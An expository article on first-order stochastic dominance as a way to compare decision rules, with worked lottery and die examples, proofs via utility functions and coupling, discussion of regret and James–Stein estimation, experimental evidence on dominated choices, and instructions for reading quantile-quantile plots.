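# First-order stochastic dominance: comparing decision rules by their output distributions and reading the quantile-quantile plot

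## Decision rules, output distributions and the definition of dominance

First-order stochastic dominance is a relation between two probability distributions. One distribution dominates another if, for every threshold, it gives at least as high a probability of a result at or above that threshold, and for some threshold it gives a higher probability. Economists use the relation to compare investments and income distributions, and statisticians call it the usual stochastic order. It can also compare decision rules, since any rule for acting under uncertainty, such as a betting strategy or a policy for when to stop searching, produces a distribution of results. In many pairs of rules, neither dominates the other. For example, one may be more likely to reach a low threshold while the other is more likely to reach a high one. Choosing between them then requires a further judgement about which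 thresholds matter.

### From a rule to a distribution

A decision rule specifies what to do in every situation that can arise. Suppose a player rolls a fair die and may then either keep the number or roll once more and accept the second number. "Keep a 4, 5 or 6, otherwise roll again" is a decision rule because it covers every possible first roll. "Roll again if the first number is disappointing" is not a decision rule until someone specifies which numbers count as disappointing.

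A decision rule and the chances in the environment determine the probability of every result. A player who keeps a first roll of 4 or more, and otherwise rolls once more, can finish on a 6 in two ways: by rolling it at once, with probability 1/6, or by rolling a 1, 2 or 3 and then a 6, with probability 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12. The total probability of a 6 is therefore 1/4, and the same is true of a 4 and a 5. A final 1, 2 or 3 can only come from the second roll, so each has probability 1/12. These six probabilities are the rule's output distribution. A player who always keeps the first roll of the same die has a different output distribution, with probability 1/6 for each number.

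A player who always keeps the first roll of a die and a player who always rerolls have the same output distribution, with probability 1/6 on every number. Comparing output distributions therefore treats the two rules as equal, even though the players end up with different numbers in most individual games. The output can be a score, a sum of money, a loss, or the time at which an algorithm finishes.

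The simplest way to compare two such distributions is by their means. Shaked and Shanthikumar (2007) point out in *Stochastic Orders*, the standard reference on the subject, that this comparison uses only two numbers, is often not very informative, and is sometimes impossible because the means do not exist. Dominance compares entire distributions, so defining it requires a way to represent them.

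### The CDF and the quantile function

Lottery A pays 4 or 6 with equal probability. Its cumulative distribution function (CDF), F_A(x), gives the probability that it pays x or less. F_A(x) is 0 for x below 4, 1/2 from 4 up to but not including 6, and 1 from 6 onward. F_A(5) is 1/2 even though the lottery never pays 5, because half the time it pays 4, which is less than 5.

The quantile function Q maps probabilities to results, the reverse of F. Q(p) is the smallest value x for which F(x) is at least p. For lottery A, Q_A(p) is 4 for p up to and including 1/2, and 6 for larger p. The median is Q(0.5), and Q(0.1) is the cutoff for the worst tenth of the results.

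Davidson's *New Palgrave* entry *Stochastic Dominance* (2006) describes the quantile function as the inverse of the CDF. That is enough when the CDF rises smoothly. If the CDF has jumps and flat stretches, the inverse needs a convention, since no x has F_A(x) = 0.25, while every x from 4 to just under 6 has F_A(x) = 0.5. Taking the smallest x with F_A(x) ≥ p gives a single value in both cases. Shaked and Shanthikumar instead take the upper end of a flat stretch, which would make the median of lottery A 6 instead of 4. The choice affects Q only at the probabilities where the CDF is flat, and it never changes whether one lottery dominates another.

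### The definition, in two forms

Suppose that more is better. Rule A dominates rule B if

F_A(x) ≤ F_B(x) for every x, and F_A(x) < F_B(x) for at least one x.

In terms of quantiles, A dominates B if

Q_A(p) ≥ Q_B(p) for every p between 0 and 1, and Q_A(p) > Q_B(p) for at least one p.

The better rule has the lower CDF, which, as Davidson remarks, often looks like the wrong way round. Davidson explains this with incomes. If x is a poverty line, F(x) is the share of people who are poor by that standard, so a population whose CDF is lower everywhere has no more poverty than the other, wherever the line is set. For a decision rule, F(x) is likewise the probability of failing to exceed x, so lower is better. Subtracting both sides from 1 reverses the inequality to give 1 − F_A(x) ≥ 1 − F_B(x), so A is at least as likely as B to exceed x. The better rule has the higher quantiles, because quantiles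 are results and a higher result is better.

The two forms are equivalent. Suppose F_A(x) ≤ F_B(x) for every x. Any x with F_A(x) ≥ p then also has F_B(x) ≥ p, so the smallest such x for B is no larger than the smallest for A, and Q_A(p) ≥ Q_B(p). Conversely, suppose Q_A(p) ≥ Q_B(p) for every p. For any x and any p up to F_A(x), Q_A(p) ≤ x, so Q_B(p) ≤ x and F_B(x) ≥ p. Since this holds for every p up to F_A(x), F_B(x) ≥ F_A(x). The strict parts of the two forms also agree, because the distribution function and the quantile function determine each other, so two rules that differ in one must differ in the other.

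Definitions vary in strictness. Davidson calls the relation weak dominance if it requires only the inequality, so that every distribution dominates itself, and strong dominance if the inequality must also be strict for at least one value, as in the definition above. Princeton University's *Stochastic Dominance* (2007) uses a stricter definition, with strict inequality at every interior point except possibly at isolated points. This is convenient for smooth distributions but too strict for lotteries with a few prizes, whose CDFs often coincide over whole intervals.

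### When less is better

For losses, costs and running times, where smaller is better, the inequalities reverse. Rule A dominates rule B if F_A(x) ≥ F_B(x) for every x, or equivalently if Q_A(p) ≤ Q_B(p) for every p, with strict inequality somewhere in each case. For running times, F(x) is the probability of finishing by time x, so a higher CDF is better. Negating every result and applying the original definition gives the same ordering.

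The terms "stochastically larger" and "dominates" can be confused. In statistics, "stochastically larger" refers to the size of the numbers, so an algorithm with a stochastically larger running time is slower. "A dominates B" means that A is the better rule, whether larger or smaller values are better.

### Three lotteries

We now compare A with two more lotteries, each with two equally likely prizes. B pays 1 or 8, C pays 3 or 5, and larger prizes are better. The CDFs change value only at the prizes, so seven rows cover every possible x.

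| Result x | F_A(x) | F_C(x) | F_B(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to under 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 to under 4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 to under 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 to under 6 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 6 to under 8 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 8 and above | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The quantile functions need only two rows.

| Probability p | Q_A(p) | Q_C(p) | Q_B(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0, up to 1/2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
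| above 1/2, below 1 | 6 | 5 | 8 |

A dominates C. In the CDF table, the entry for A is never above the entry for C, and it is lower in two rows, from 3 to under 4 and from 5 to under 6. The quantile table shows this more quickly, because 4 is greater than 3 and 6 is greater than 5. Princeton University's notes also describe a dominant distribution as the result of shifting probability from lower values to higher ones. Shifting C's probability of one half on 3 to 4, and its probability of one half on 5 to 6, produces A.

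B cannot be turned into A by only shifting probability upward, because the half of B's probability on 8 would have to move down to 6. A has the lower CDF between 1 and 4, and B has the lower CDF between 6 and 8. A's quantiles are higher than B's in the bottom half of the distribution (4 against 1) and lower in the top half (6 against 8). Neither lottery dominates, because each is strictly better at some quantiles. A quantile-quantile plot, which plots the quantiles of one rule against those of the other, shows this crossing as points on both sides of the line of equality.

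Crossings are also easy to find among sensible rules for the die game. The keep-4-or-more rule dominates always keeping the first roll, because its probabilities of finishing on at most 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 1, 2, 3, 6 and 9 twelfths, against 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 twelfths. A greedier rule keeps only a 6. It finishes on a 6 with probability 11/36, against 9/36 for the keep-4-or-more rule, and on a 3 or less with probability 15/36, against 9/36. Neither of these two rules dominates the other, because the greedier one has a better chance of the best result but also a higher chance of a poor one.

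The check is the same for continuous distributions, except that it compares curves instead of rows. Princeton University's notes give a pair of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1 with CDFs F₁(W) = 4W³ − 3W⁴ and F₂(W) = 6W² − 8W³ + 3W⁴. The difference F₂(W) − F₁(W) = 6W²(1 − W)² is positive everywhere strictly between 0 and 1, so distribution 1 dominates. For example, the probability of a result of 0.5 or less is about 0.31 under distribution 1 and 0.69 under distribution 2.

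### A partial order

If A and B are different output distributions, either A dominates B, B dominates A, or neither dominates the other. *Betting on Bets* (Arnold, Choe and colleagues, 2026), a paper on testing for dominance as data arrive, formally describes weak dominance as a partial order. It is reflexive (each distribution weakly dominates itself), antisymmetric (two distributions that weakly dominate each other are the same) and transitive (if A weakly dominates B and B weakly dominates C, then A weakly dominates C). It is not complete, because distributions whose CDFs cross are incomparable.

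Two lotteries are not necessarily equally good when neither dominates the other. Lottery B is incomparable with A and also with C, where the quantiles are 1 against 3 and then 8 against 5. If incomparable meant equally good, A and C would both be as good as B and hence as good as each other, but A dominates C.

Ranking by means, by contrast, is complete wherever the means exist. Lottery A has a mean of 5, B of 4.5 and C of 4. B has a higher mean than C but does not dominate it. Dominance does imply a higher mean when the means are finite, because the mean is the average of Q(p) over all p. Since B has a lower mean than A, B cannot dominate A, and it remains only to check whether A dominates B. A dominant rule also cannot have a worse worst case or a worse best case than its rival. B has both the lowest and the highest prize of the three lotteries, so it can neither dominate nor be dominated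 by either of the others.

### Dominance state by state

Under a stricter relation, statewise dominance, rule A dominates rule B if it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some state. If that state has positive probability, A also dominates B in the ordinary sense, because whenever A's result is x or less, B's must be too, so F_A(x) ≤ F_B(x).

The converse fails, because an output distribution doesn't show which result occurs in which state. Suppose one fair coin toss settles both A and C. Heads pays 6 under A and 5 under C, and tails pays 4 under A and 3 under C, so A is ahead in both states. If C's prizes are swapped, so that it pays 3 on heads and 5 on tails, C beats A on tails and A no longer dominates statewise. Neither output distribution has changed, so A still has first-order dominance over C. Arnold and colleagues use this same pair of lotteries,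 rescaled to prizes between 0 and 1, to show how the pairing of prizes can make dominance slower to detect from data, though it doesn't affect whether dominance holds.

In the die game, too, the dominant rule can give a worse result on particular rolls. If the first roll is a 3 and the second a 1, the keep-4-or-more player ends with 1, while a player who stuck with the first roll would have had 3. Of the 36 possible pairs of rolls, the dominant rule does worse in 3 and better in 12.

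However, the results can always be paired so that the dominant rule never gives the worse one. If p is drawn at random between 0 and 1, and rule A pays Q_A(p) while rule C pays Q_C(p), both lotteries keep their own distributions and A pays more every time. *Some Theory of Stochastic Dominance* (Mosler and Scarsini, 1991) presents the general theorem that one distribution weakly dominates another exactly when two random variables with those distributions exist such that the first is never below the second. First-order dominance is therefore statewise dominance under some pairing of the results, which need not be the actual one. This means it can also compare rules whose results have no actual pairing, such as two search rules that people tried on separate occasions.

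### Where the idea came from

Statisticians used the relation before economists widely adopted it. Mann and Whitney (1947), in *On a Test of Whether one of Two Random Variables is Stochastically Larger...*, proposed a rank-based test of whether two variables with continuous CDFs f and g have the same distribution. They showed that the test is consistent, meaning that it will detect a difference with enough data, when f(x) > g(x) for every x. This is the strictest form of the CDF inequality, and it makes the variable with CDF g stochastically larger. Lehmann (1955), in *Ordered Families of Distributions*, compared several ways of formalizing the idea that a larger parameter goes with larger values of the random variable. Mosler and Scarsini credit the usual stochastic dominance order to that paper.

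Fishburn (1989), in *Stochastic Dominance in Nonlinear Utility Theory*, traces the mathematical roots of stochastic dominance to work by Karamata in 1932 and dates the idea's entry into decision theory to the early 1950s. Fishburn lists Quirk and Saposnik's *Admissibility and Measurable Utility Functions* (1962) among the early contributions. Its title reflects the link between dominance and utility, which is that everyone who maximizes expected utility and prefers more to less will prefer the dominant distribution. By Fishburn's account, dominance became a central topic in economics only with a group of papers around 1969–71, including Hadar and Russell's *Rules for ordering uncertain prospects* (1969).

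## Why dominance is accepted as a test, and what it leaves out

Dominance is accepted as a test mainly because it does not depend on anyone's attitude to risk. Suppose a decision maker assigns a utility u(x) to each result x and prefers the rule with the higher expected utility. The function u is non-decreasing if a larger result never has a lower utility. Rule A weakly dominates rule B exactly when A gives at least as much expected utility as B for every non-decreasing u. When A dominates B, cautious and reckless people can therefore agree on A without settling how much risk is reasonable.

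### The utility theorem

Suppose everyone with a non-decreasing utility function gets at least as much expected utility from A as from B. For any threshold t, a person who cares only about exceeding t has the utility function u(x) = 1 if x > t and 0 otherwise. This function is non-decreasing and its expected value is the probability of exceeding t, so 1 − F_A(t) ≥ 1 − F_B(t), which means F_A(t) ≤ F_B(t). This holds for every t, so A weakly dominates B.

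For the other direction, suppose that A weakly dominates B, so that Q_A(p) ≥ Q_B(p) for every p. Draw p uniformly between 0 and 1. Q_A(p) is at most x exactly when p is at most F_A(x), which happens with probability F_A(x), so Q_A(p) has the output distribution of rule A. In the same way, Q_B(p) has the output distribution of rule B. Since u is non-decreasing,

E[u(A)] = ∫₀¹ u(Q_A(p)) dp ≥ ∫₀¹ u(Q_B(p)) dp = E[u(B)],

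provided that both expectations exist.

If A strictly dominates B, everyone with a strictly increasing utility function strictly prefers A, as long as the expected utilities are finite. Quantile functions are continuous from the left, so if Q_A exceeds Q_B at some p, it also does so on a short interval just below p. That interval adds a positive amount to the difference in expected utility between A and B.

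The three lotteries from the previous section, each with two equally likely prizes, illustrate this. A pays 4 or 6, B pays 1 or 8, and C pays 3 or 5. With the cautious utility function √x, the expected utilities are 2.22 for A, 1.98 for C and 1.91 for B. With the risk-loving function x², they are 26 for A, 17 for C and 32.5 for B. A must rank above C in both cases because it dominates C, but A ranks above B only with √x.

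The first half of the proof also works if we replace the utility function that jumps at a single threshold t, which hardly anyone has, with a smooth, strictly increasing one. If the smooth function rises steeply enough near t, it has almost the same expected value as the step. So if F_A(t) > F_B(t) at even one threshold, someone with a smooth, strictly increasing utility function prefers B. That person may have to be risk-loving over part of the range, and considering only risk-averse people gives a different relation, second-order dominance.

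The theorem compares two options at a time, so it can fail to rule out a poor option when there are three. Cheng and Börgers (2023), in *Dominance and Optimality*, give an example with a gamble that pays $0 or $2 with equal probability, a sure $1, and a ticket that pays $0, $1 or $2 with probabilities 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9. Neither the gamble nor the sure dollar dominates the ticket, because the gamble is more likely to pay nothing and the sure dollar never pays $2. But a mixture that picks the gamble with probability 2/3 and the sure dollar with probability 1/3 pays $0, $1 or $2 with probability 1/3 each, which dominates the ticket. So for every non-decreasing utility function, either the gamble or the sure dollar is at least as good as the ticket. Cheng and Börgers prove that an option is the unique best choice for some non-decreasing utility function exactly when no mixture of the other options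 dominates it or has the same distribution. Comparing rules in pairs can therefore show that one rule dominates another, but not that an undominated rule is the unique best choice for some such utility function.

People who reject expected utility can still accept dominance. Someone who ranks rules by their medians, or by any other single quantile, never ranks a dominant rule below its rival. People who distort probabilities, for instance by treating 1/2 as 0.6, can violate dominance if they weight each prize separately. They would value a lottery with equal chances of 99 and 100 at 0.6 × 99 + 0.6 × 100 = 119.4, which is more than a sure 100, even though the sure 100 dominates the lottery. Wakker, in *Transforming Probabilities Without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, argues for the economist John Quiggin's anticipated utility, which instead distorts the probability of getting at least a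 given prize. The chance of getting 100 becomes 0.6, the remaining weight of 0.4 goes to 99, and the lottery is worth 99.6, less than the sure 100. Dominance is used here to test the theory of choice itself, because a theory that ranks the lottery above the sure 100 looks mistaken.

### Coupling

A second argument for dominance uses no utility function. The single random p in the proof above pairs the two rules' results so that A's is never worse. Probabilists call such a pairing a coupling, which puts two random results on one probability space without changing either distribution.

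In the die game, the keep-4-or-more rule does worse than always keeping the first roll on some pairs of rolls. But a fair twelve-sided die can produce both output distributions, with each face giving one result for each rule, so that keep-4-or-more never does worse on any face.

| Face of the twelve-sided die | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
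| Keep 4 or more | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Keep first roll | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

Each row contains every result with the right frequency, and the upper entry is never smaller than the lower one.

Jeffrey Sanford Russell, in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, uses this fact to derive dominance from two simpler principles. The first is that an option certain to turn out at least as well as another is at least as good. The second, which Russell calls Stochasticism, is that two options with the same probability distribution over outcomes are equally good. In Russell's example, a card is drawn from a shuffled deck, and the prize is a scooter. A ticket that wins on any red card has a 1/2 chance, and a ticket that wins on a club has a 1/4 chance. The red ticket isn't certain to do as well as the club ticket, since a club might come up. But a ticket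 that wins on a diamond has the same distribution as the club ticket, and the red ticket wins whenever the diamond ticket does. So the red ticket is at least as good as the diamond ticket, which is exactly as good as the club ticket.

The same steps work for any two rules with numerical results. If A weakly dominates B, a coupling gives us A′, with the same distribution as A, and B′, with the same distribution as B, such that A′ is certain to do at least as well as B′. By Stochasticism, A is as good as A′ and B is as good as B′, so A is at least as good as B. Anyone who prefers B must therefore reject Stochasticism, the principle about certainty, or the transitivity of "at least as good as". Most serious objections are to Stochasticism.

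### Mean, median and the chance of winning

Rules are commonly compared by their means, their medians, or the probability that one pays more than the other. These comparisons are easier to apply than dominance, but none of them implies it. Suppose rule G pays 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, while rule S always pays 5. G has the higher mean (6 against 5), the higher median (10 against 5) and a 60% chance of paying more than S. But G does not dominate S, because G pays at least 1 with probability only 0.6, while S always does. A person who needs 5 to pay the rent has good reason to choose S.

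The three comparisons can also disagree. A rule that yields 4 with probability 0.6 and 9 with probability 0.4 has a mean of 6, which is better than S, but its median is 4 and it beats S only 40% of the time.

A better than even chance of winning is the least reliable of the three, because it can rank options in a circle. For example, three fair three-sided dice could have faces 2, 4 and 9 (X), 1, 6 and 8 (Y), and 3, 5 and 7 (Z). In independent rolls, X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each with probability 5/9. Dominance can't form a circle because it is transitive. None of these dice dominates another, since all three have a mean of 5 and a dominant die would need a higher mean.

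If one rule dominates another, its median result is at least as high. But it does not necessarily have a better than even chance of beating the other, because that chance depends on the joint distribution of their results.

### What an output distribution omits

Lottery A dominates C, but if one coin toss settles both and C pays its larger prize when A pays its smaller one, A pays less half the time. A dominant rule can pay less even more often. Suppose rule D pays 31, 11 and 21 in three equally likely states, and rule E pays 10, 20 and 30 in the same states. D dominates E because its sorted payoffs of 11, 21 and 31 are each one unit higher than E's, but E pays more in two of the three states. With n states arranged in the same way, the dominant rule pays less in all but one.

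In a contest where only finishing ahead counts, this makes D the worse choice against an opponent who uses E. The result to compare is then the win or loss, not the money. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, D has a 1/3 chance of a 1 and E has a 2/3 chance, so E dominates D. Fund managers whose pay depends on beating a rival are in a similar position. If the two rules' money results are independent, the rule that dominates in money wins at least as often as it loses. Two independent players who both use E are each as likely to win as to lose, by symmetry. Giving one of them the better distribution cannot lower that player's chance of winning or raise the chance of losing.

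The pairing also matters to people who expect to regret a choice when they learn what the alternative would have paid. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) uses two lotteries, here called L and M, with prizes in euros.

| Probability of the state | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery L | 0 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Lottery M | 9 | 9 | 0 | 30 |

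Lotteries L and M both pay 30 with probability 20%. L pays at least 9 with probability 62% and M with probability 58%, so L dominates. But a person who chooses L has a 20% chance of getting nothing and learning that M would have paid 30. If the pain of regret grows with the square of the missed amount, the expected pain is about 195 for choosing L and 122 for choosing M. In a 1992 experiment by Loomes and colleagues, with payoffs in pounds a third as large as these, 42% of 90 subjects chose the dominated lottery.

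Quiggin (1990), in *Stochastic Dominance in Regret Theory*, shows that this conflict is built into regret theory, a model of choice in which the value of a result depends on what the rejected option would have paid. In general the theory requires some violations of first-order dominance, but regret-theoretic preferences do obey a dominance rule that is weaker than first-order dominance and stronger than statewise dominance. The conflict comes from how the options' results are paired. For independent lotteries, Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2023), in *Regret theory, Allais’ Paradox, and Savage’s omelet*, find that a fairly general regret criterion is consistent with stochastic dominance.

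Herweg and colleagues tested whether choices such as M are mistakes. They asked subjects whether they wanted their choices made for them according to each of four principles, including dominance. The subjects then chose between lotteries and had a chance to revise both sets of answers. A violation counted as a mistake if the subject corrected it and ended up endorsing the principle, and as intentional if the subject kept the choice and did not endorse the principle. Across the four principles, nearly 70% of the violations that met either definition were intentional. Significantly more subjects violated each of the other three principles intentionally than by mistake, but this was not true of dominance. Earlier experiments also found that regret effects are much smaller when subjects read a verbal description of the lotteries instead of a table that lines up the prizes by state. People's dominated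 choices in such problems therefore seem to depend partly on how easy the comparison is to see, which makes them weak evidence against dominance as a standard.

For many decisions, it doesn't matter how the outcomes of the two options are paired. A saver choosing one of two retirement plans needs only the two distributions of final wealth, provided they don't care what the other plan would have paid. The same is true of an engineer choosing one algorithm to install. But the outcomes compared must include everything the decision maker cares about. Suppose one ticket pays $100,000 if its number comes up in a draw, and another pays $100,000 if the owner's house burns down, which is equally likely. The payments have the same distribution, but the owner's total wealth is distributed differently under the two tickets, because the second pays only when the owner has lost a house.

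### One distribution for each state of nature

So far every rule has had a single output distribution, but in statistics a rule usually has many, one for each possible truth. For example, a doctor who uses trial data to choose between an old and a new treatment does not know which is better, and the probability of choosing wrongly depends on which one is. In statistical decision theory, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, each possible truth is called a state of nature. Wald compared rules by their mean loss in each state. A more demanding comparison uses the entire distribution of loss. One rule is preferable to another if its loss distribution is at least as good in every state (weak dominance) and better in at least one (strict dominance).

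Suppose the loss is 1 for choosing the worse treatment and 0 otherwise. A strict rule, which adopts the new treatment only on strong evidence, errs 5% of the time if the new treatment is worse and 40% of the time if it is better. A lenient rule errs 20% of the time in either state. The strict rule has the better loss distribution when the new treatment is worse, and the lenient rule does when the new treatment is better, so neither is preferable in both states.

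A doctor who assigns probabilities to the states can average the loss distributions, but the ranking then depends on those probabilities. If the two states are equally likely, the strict rule errs 22.5% of the time and the lenient rule 20%, so the lenient rule dominates after averaging. If the new treatment has an 80% chance of being worse, the strict rule errs 12% of the time and dominates. A rule that is at least as good in every state is also at least as good after averaging with any probabilities, but a comparison under one set of probabilities doesn't show that a rule is at least as good in every state.

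In this example, mean loss and dominance give the same ranking within each state because the only possible losses are 0 and 1, so the error probability determines the whole loss distribution. The rankings can differ when more than two losses are possible. A famous case is estimating three unknown quantities from one measurement of each, with independent, normally distributed measurement errors of variance 1. The usual estimate is the three measurements themselves. The James–Stein estimator multiplies each measurement by 1 − 1/s, where s is the sum of their squares. If the loss is the sum of the squared errors, James–Stein has a lower mean loss than the usual estimate whatever the true values are.

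The James–Stein estimate does not dominate the usual estimate. When all three true values are 0, the mean loss is 2 for James–Stein and 3 for the usual estimate. The loss exceeds 5 with probability 9.1% under James–Stein and 17.2% under the usual estimate, but it exceeds 15 with probability 0.45% under James–Stein and 0.18% under the usual estimate. These rare large losses occur when all three measurements fall very close to 0. Then 1 − 1/s is a large negative number, and multiplying the measurements by it gives estimates far from 0, with the opposite sign.

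The positive-part version of the estimator avoids this by replacing any negative multiplier with 0. When the true values are all 0, its loss is never larger than that of the usual estimate, whatever the measurements. *Universal Domination and Stochastic Domination* (Hwang, 1985) shows that one estimator improves on another under every non-decreasing function of the distance between estimate and truth exactly when it stochastically dominates the other. This is the utility theorem applied to losses in every state. The paper also proves that no positive-part estimator of the James–Stein type passes this test against the usual estimate when the errors are normal, independent and of equal variance. The positive-part estimator must therefore fail to dominate the usual estimate at some true values other than 0.

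Brown and Hwang (1989), in *Universal Domination and Stochastic Domination*, extended the result to every estimator. Under the same conditions, none dominates the usual estimate in all states, however many quantities are estimated. If the errors are correlated or have different variances, some estimator dominates it once there are enough quantities. The usual estimate is therefore inferior on mean squared error when three or more quantities are estimated, but someone who weighs large errors differently can still have reason to use it.

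### Outcomes that cannot all be ranked

The definition of dominance assumes that any two results can be compared. This holds for sums of money and running times, but may fail when a result has several aspects with no common scale. Russell gives the example of a writer, Inga, who wants good espresso and a relaxed atmosphere. She prefers having both to having only one, and having only one to having neither. But she does not rank good espresso alone against a relaxed atmosphere alone, and does not regard them as equally good.

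The Percolator gives her both coffee and atmosphere with probability 2/3, but with probability 1/3 it is closed and she gets neither. Quixote's gives her both, only coffee, or only atmosphere, with probability 1/3 each. For each possible outcome, the usual test compares the two options' probabilities of giving her something at least as good.

| Standard to meet | Percolator | Quixote's |
|---|---|---|
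| Both | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| At least as good as coffee alone | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| At least as good as atmosphere alone | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| At least as good as neither | 1 | 1 |
| Coffee, atmosphere or both | 2/3 | 1 |

The first four rows are the usual test, and the Percolator passes it. But if a closed shop would ruin Inga's day, Quixote's is the more sensible choice. No coupling can make the Percolator at least as good as Quixote's every time, because the Percolator gives her the worst outcome a third of the time, which never happens at Quixote's.

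Russell's first repair is to add standards like the one in the last row. A set of outcomes is an upper set if, for each outcome in it, it also contains everything at least as good. Under the repaired test, A dominates B only if, for each upper set, A is at least as likely as B to land in it. "Coffee, atmosphere or both" is an upper set that does not correspond to any single outcome, and the Percolator is less likely to land in it. Neither coffee shop now dominates the other, so the choice depends on how bad a wasted day would be.

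Comparing the probabilities of upper sets is sufficient when the outcomes can be listed one by one, but Russell shows that it can fail when outcomes vary continuously. Suppose Lexy values both love and money, but prefers any increase in love, however small, to any amount of money. Her level of love will be a random number between 0 and 1 whatever she does, and she can take a $100 bill or leave it. Every upper set consists of all outcomes above some level of love, with or without the outcomes exactly at that level. Since any exact level has probability zero, taking the $100 never changes the probability of an upper set. The test therefore counts leaving the bill as at least as good as taking it, which is absurd.

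Russell's final definition therefore goes back to coupling. A weakly dominates B if there is a joint distribution of their outcomes that preserves each option's distribution and makes A's outcome at least as good as B's with probability 1. No such joint distribution exists for leaving the $100. When outcomes are ordinary numbers, this definition, the upper-set test and the comparison of CDFs all agree, so the repair changes nothing for payoffs or stopping times. It would matter for a search rule judged on both its speed and the quality of what it finds, if there were no way to weigh one against the other.

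### How often people choose dominated options

If dominance is as compelling as these arguments suggest, people should rarely choose an option they can see is dominated. *Violations of first-order stochastic dominance* (Williams, 2023) compares choices across several tasks that economists use to measure attitudes to risk. It analyzes data from 140 of the University of California, Santa Cruz students who took part in an earlier experiment.

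In the budget-line task, a subject divides a budget between two securities, each of which pays out in only one of two states. Suppose the states are equally likely, the budget is 12, and the securities cost 0.4 and 0.6 per unit. A subject who buys 7.5 units of the cheaper security and 15 of the more expensive one spends the whole budget. Swapping the quantities gives the same distribution of payoffs for 10.5, leaving 1.5 to buy more of either security. Williams proves that a choice is dominated exactly when it includes less of one security than the other, even though the first is at least as likely to pay, costs no more, and is strictly better in at least one of these respects.

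The budget-jar tasks offer similar securities through sliders, and one version lets subjects keep some cash. In the price-list task, subjects choose between a safer and a riskier lottery in each of six rows, and switching back and forth can produce a dominated combination. The dot task uses two points on a line to present the same kind of choice, at one of two prices. The table gives the rate of dominated choices among trials that allowed one. The simulated agents maximize expected utility, and their risk aversion varies randomly between decisions.

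| Task | Dominated choices by subjects | Simulated agents | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget line | 263 of 1,960 (13.4%) | 7.2% | 38.8% |
| Budget jars, cash can be kept | 131 of 1,278 (10.3%) | 15.4% | 38.9% |
| Budget jars, no cash kept | 135 of 1,247 (10.8%) | 11.7% | 38.8% |
| Price list | 23 of 280 (8.2%) | 4.6% | 90.4% |
| Dots, price 0.81 | 8 of 70 (11.4%) | 8.6% | 90.0% |
| Dots, price 0.58 | 13 of 70 (18.6%) | 8.6% | 90.0% |

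Subjects did far better than random choice in every task. The two dot tasks differ by only five choices, so we can infer little from them about the effect of the price. The difference between the budget line and the jars is based on many more trials. Many of the budget-line violations were only a few dozen pixels from a point that no other choice dominates, so they could have been imprecise clicks.

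Williams also measured how serious the violations were, using the ratio of the quantities bought and the strength of the advantage in price and probability. Only 39 of the 4,485 budget-line and jar trials (0.9%) met the cutoff for a major violation, compared with an expected 13.4% under random choice. The cutoff is lenient, since the example above wastes an eighth of the budget and still counts as minor. But even under a much stricter cutoff that would count that example as major, more than four-fifths of the budget-line violations are minor.

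About 14% of subjects never made a dominated choice, another 14% made exactly one, and the most any subject made was 16 in 38 opportunities. No one made more than six major violations, and 77% made none. These rates are far below the 42% who chose the dominated lottery in the regret experiment, where the table of prizes drew attention to a large missed gain and subjects had to add up probabilities across states to see which lottery was better.

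## Drawing and reading the quantile-quantile plot

A quantile-quantile plot, or QQ plot, compares two rules at every quantile. For each probability p, it has a point with horizontal coordinate Q_B(p) and vertical coordinate Q_A(p). At p = 0.5, for example, the horizontal coordinate is B's median and the vertical coordinate is A's median. The quantile definition of dominance compares these two numbers at every p, so we can check for dominance by looking at which side of the line y = x the points lie on.

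### Drawing the plot

Comparing two rules requires choosing, before running either, which number counts as the result. A bettor's wealth after 100 bets and the highest wealth reached along the way are different outputs, and a rule can dominate on one without dominating on the other. Both rules must also face the same environment, such as the same starting wealth and odds, or the same mix of problems. Otherwise, a difference between the distributions may come from the environment rather than the rules.

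Then run each rule many times and record the results. Five runs of each are enough to show the method.

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of rule A | 12 | 7 | 15 | 9 | 10 |
| Payoff of rule B | 8 | 11 | 3 | 14 | 6 |

The plot pairs the two rules' payoffs in order from smallest to largest. Sorted, A's payoffs are 7, 9, 10, 12 and 15, and B's are 3, 6, 8, 11 and 14, so the points are (3, 7), (6, 9), (8, 10), (11, 12) and (14, 15). The plot also includes the line of equality, y = x, which rises at 45 degrees because both axes use the same scale. All five points lie above this line.

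Sorting is essential because a scatter plot of the unsorted pairs would show how the rules compare in each run, which dominance ignores. That plot would have two points below the line, since B had the higher payoff in runs 2 and 4.

If the samples differ in size, their sorted results can't be paired one to one. NIST's *Quantile-Quantile Plot*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the usual solution, which is to take the quantile levels from the smaller sample and interpolate in the larger one. Suppose A has four results and B has ten. A common convention places the i-th of n sorted results at level (i − 0.5)/n, so A's smallest result is at level 0.125. B's two smallest results are at levels 0.05 and 0.15, and 0.125 is three-quarters of the way from the first to the second. If those results are 3 and 5, the interpolated quantile for B is 4.5.

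This method can miss a crossing when one sample is much smaller. Suppose two runs of A give 5 and 10, and ten runs of B give 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 9 and 9. A's results are at levels 0.25 and 0.75, where B's quantiles are 3 and 9. The plot therefore has only the points (3, 5) and (9, 10), both above the line. But without interpolation, A's quantile is 5 for every p up to 0.5, while B's is 6 or 7 when p is between 0.3 and 0.5, so neither sample dominates the other. An exact comparison uses the quantile functions as originally defined and checks every interval between jumps.

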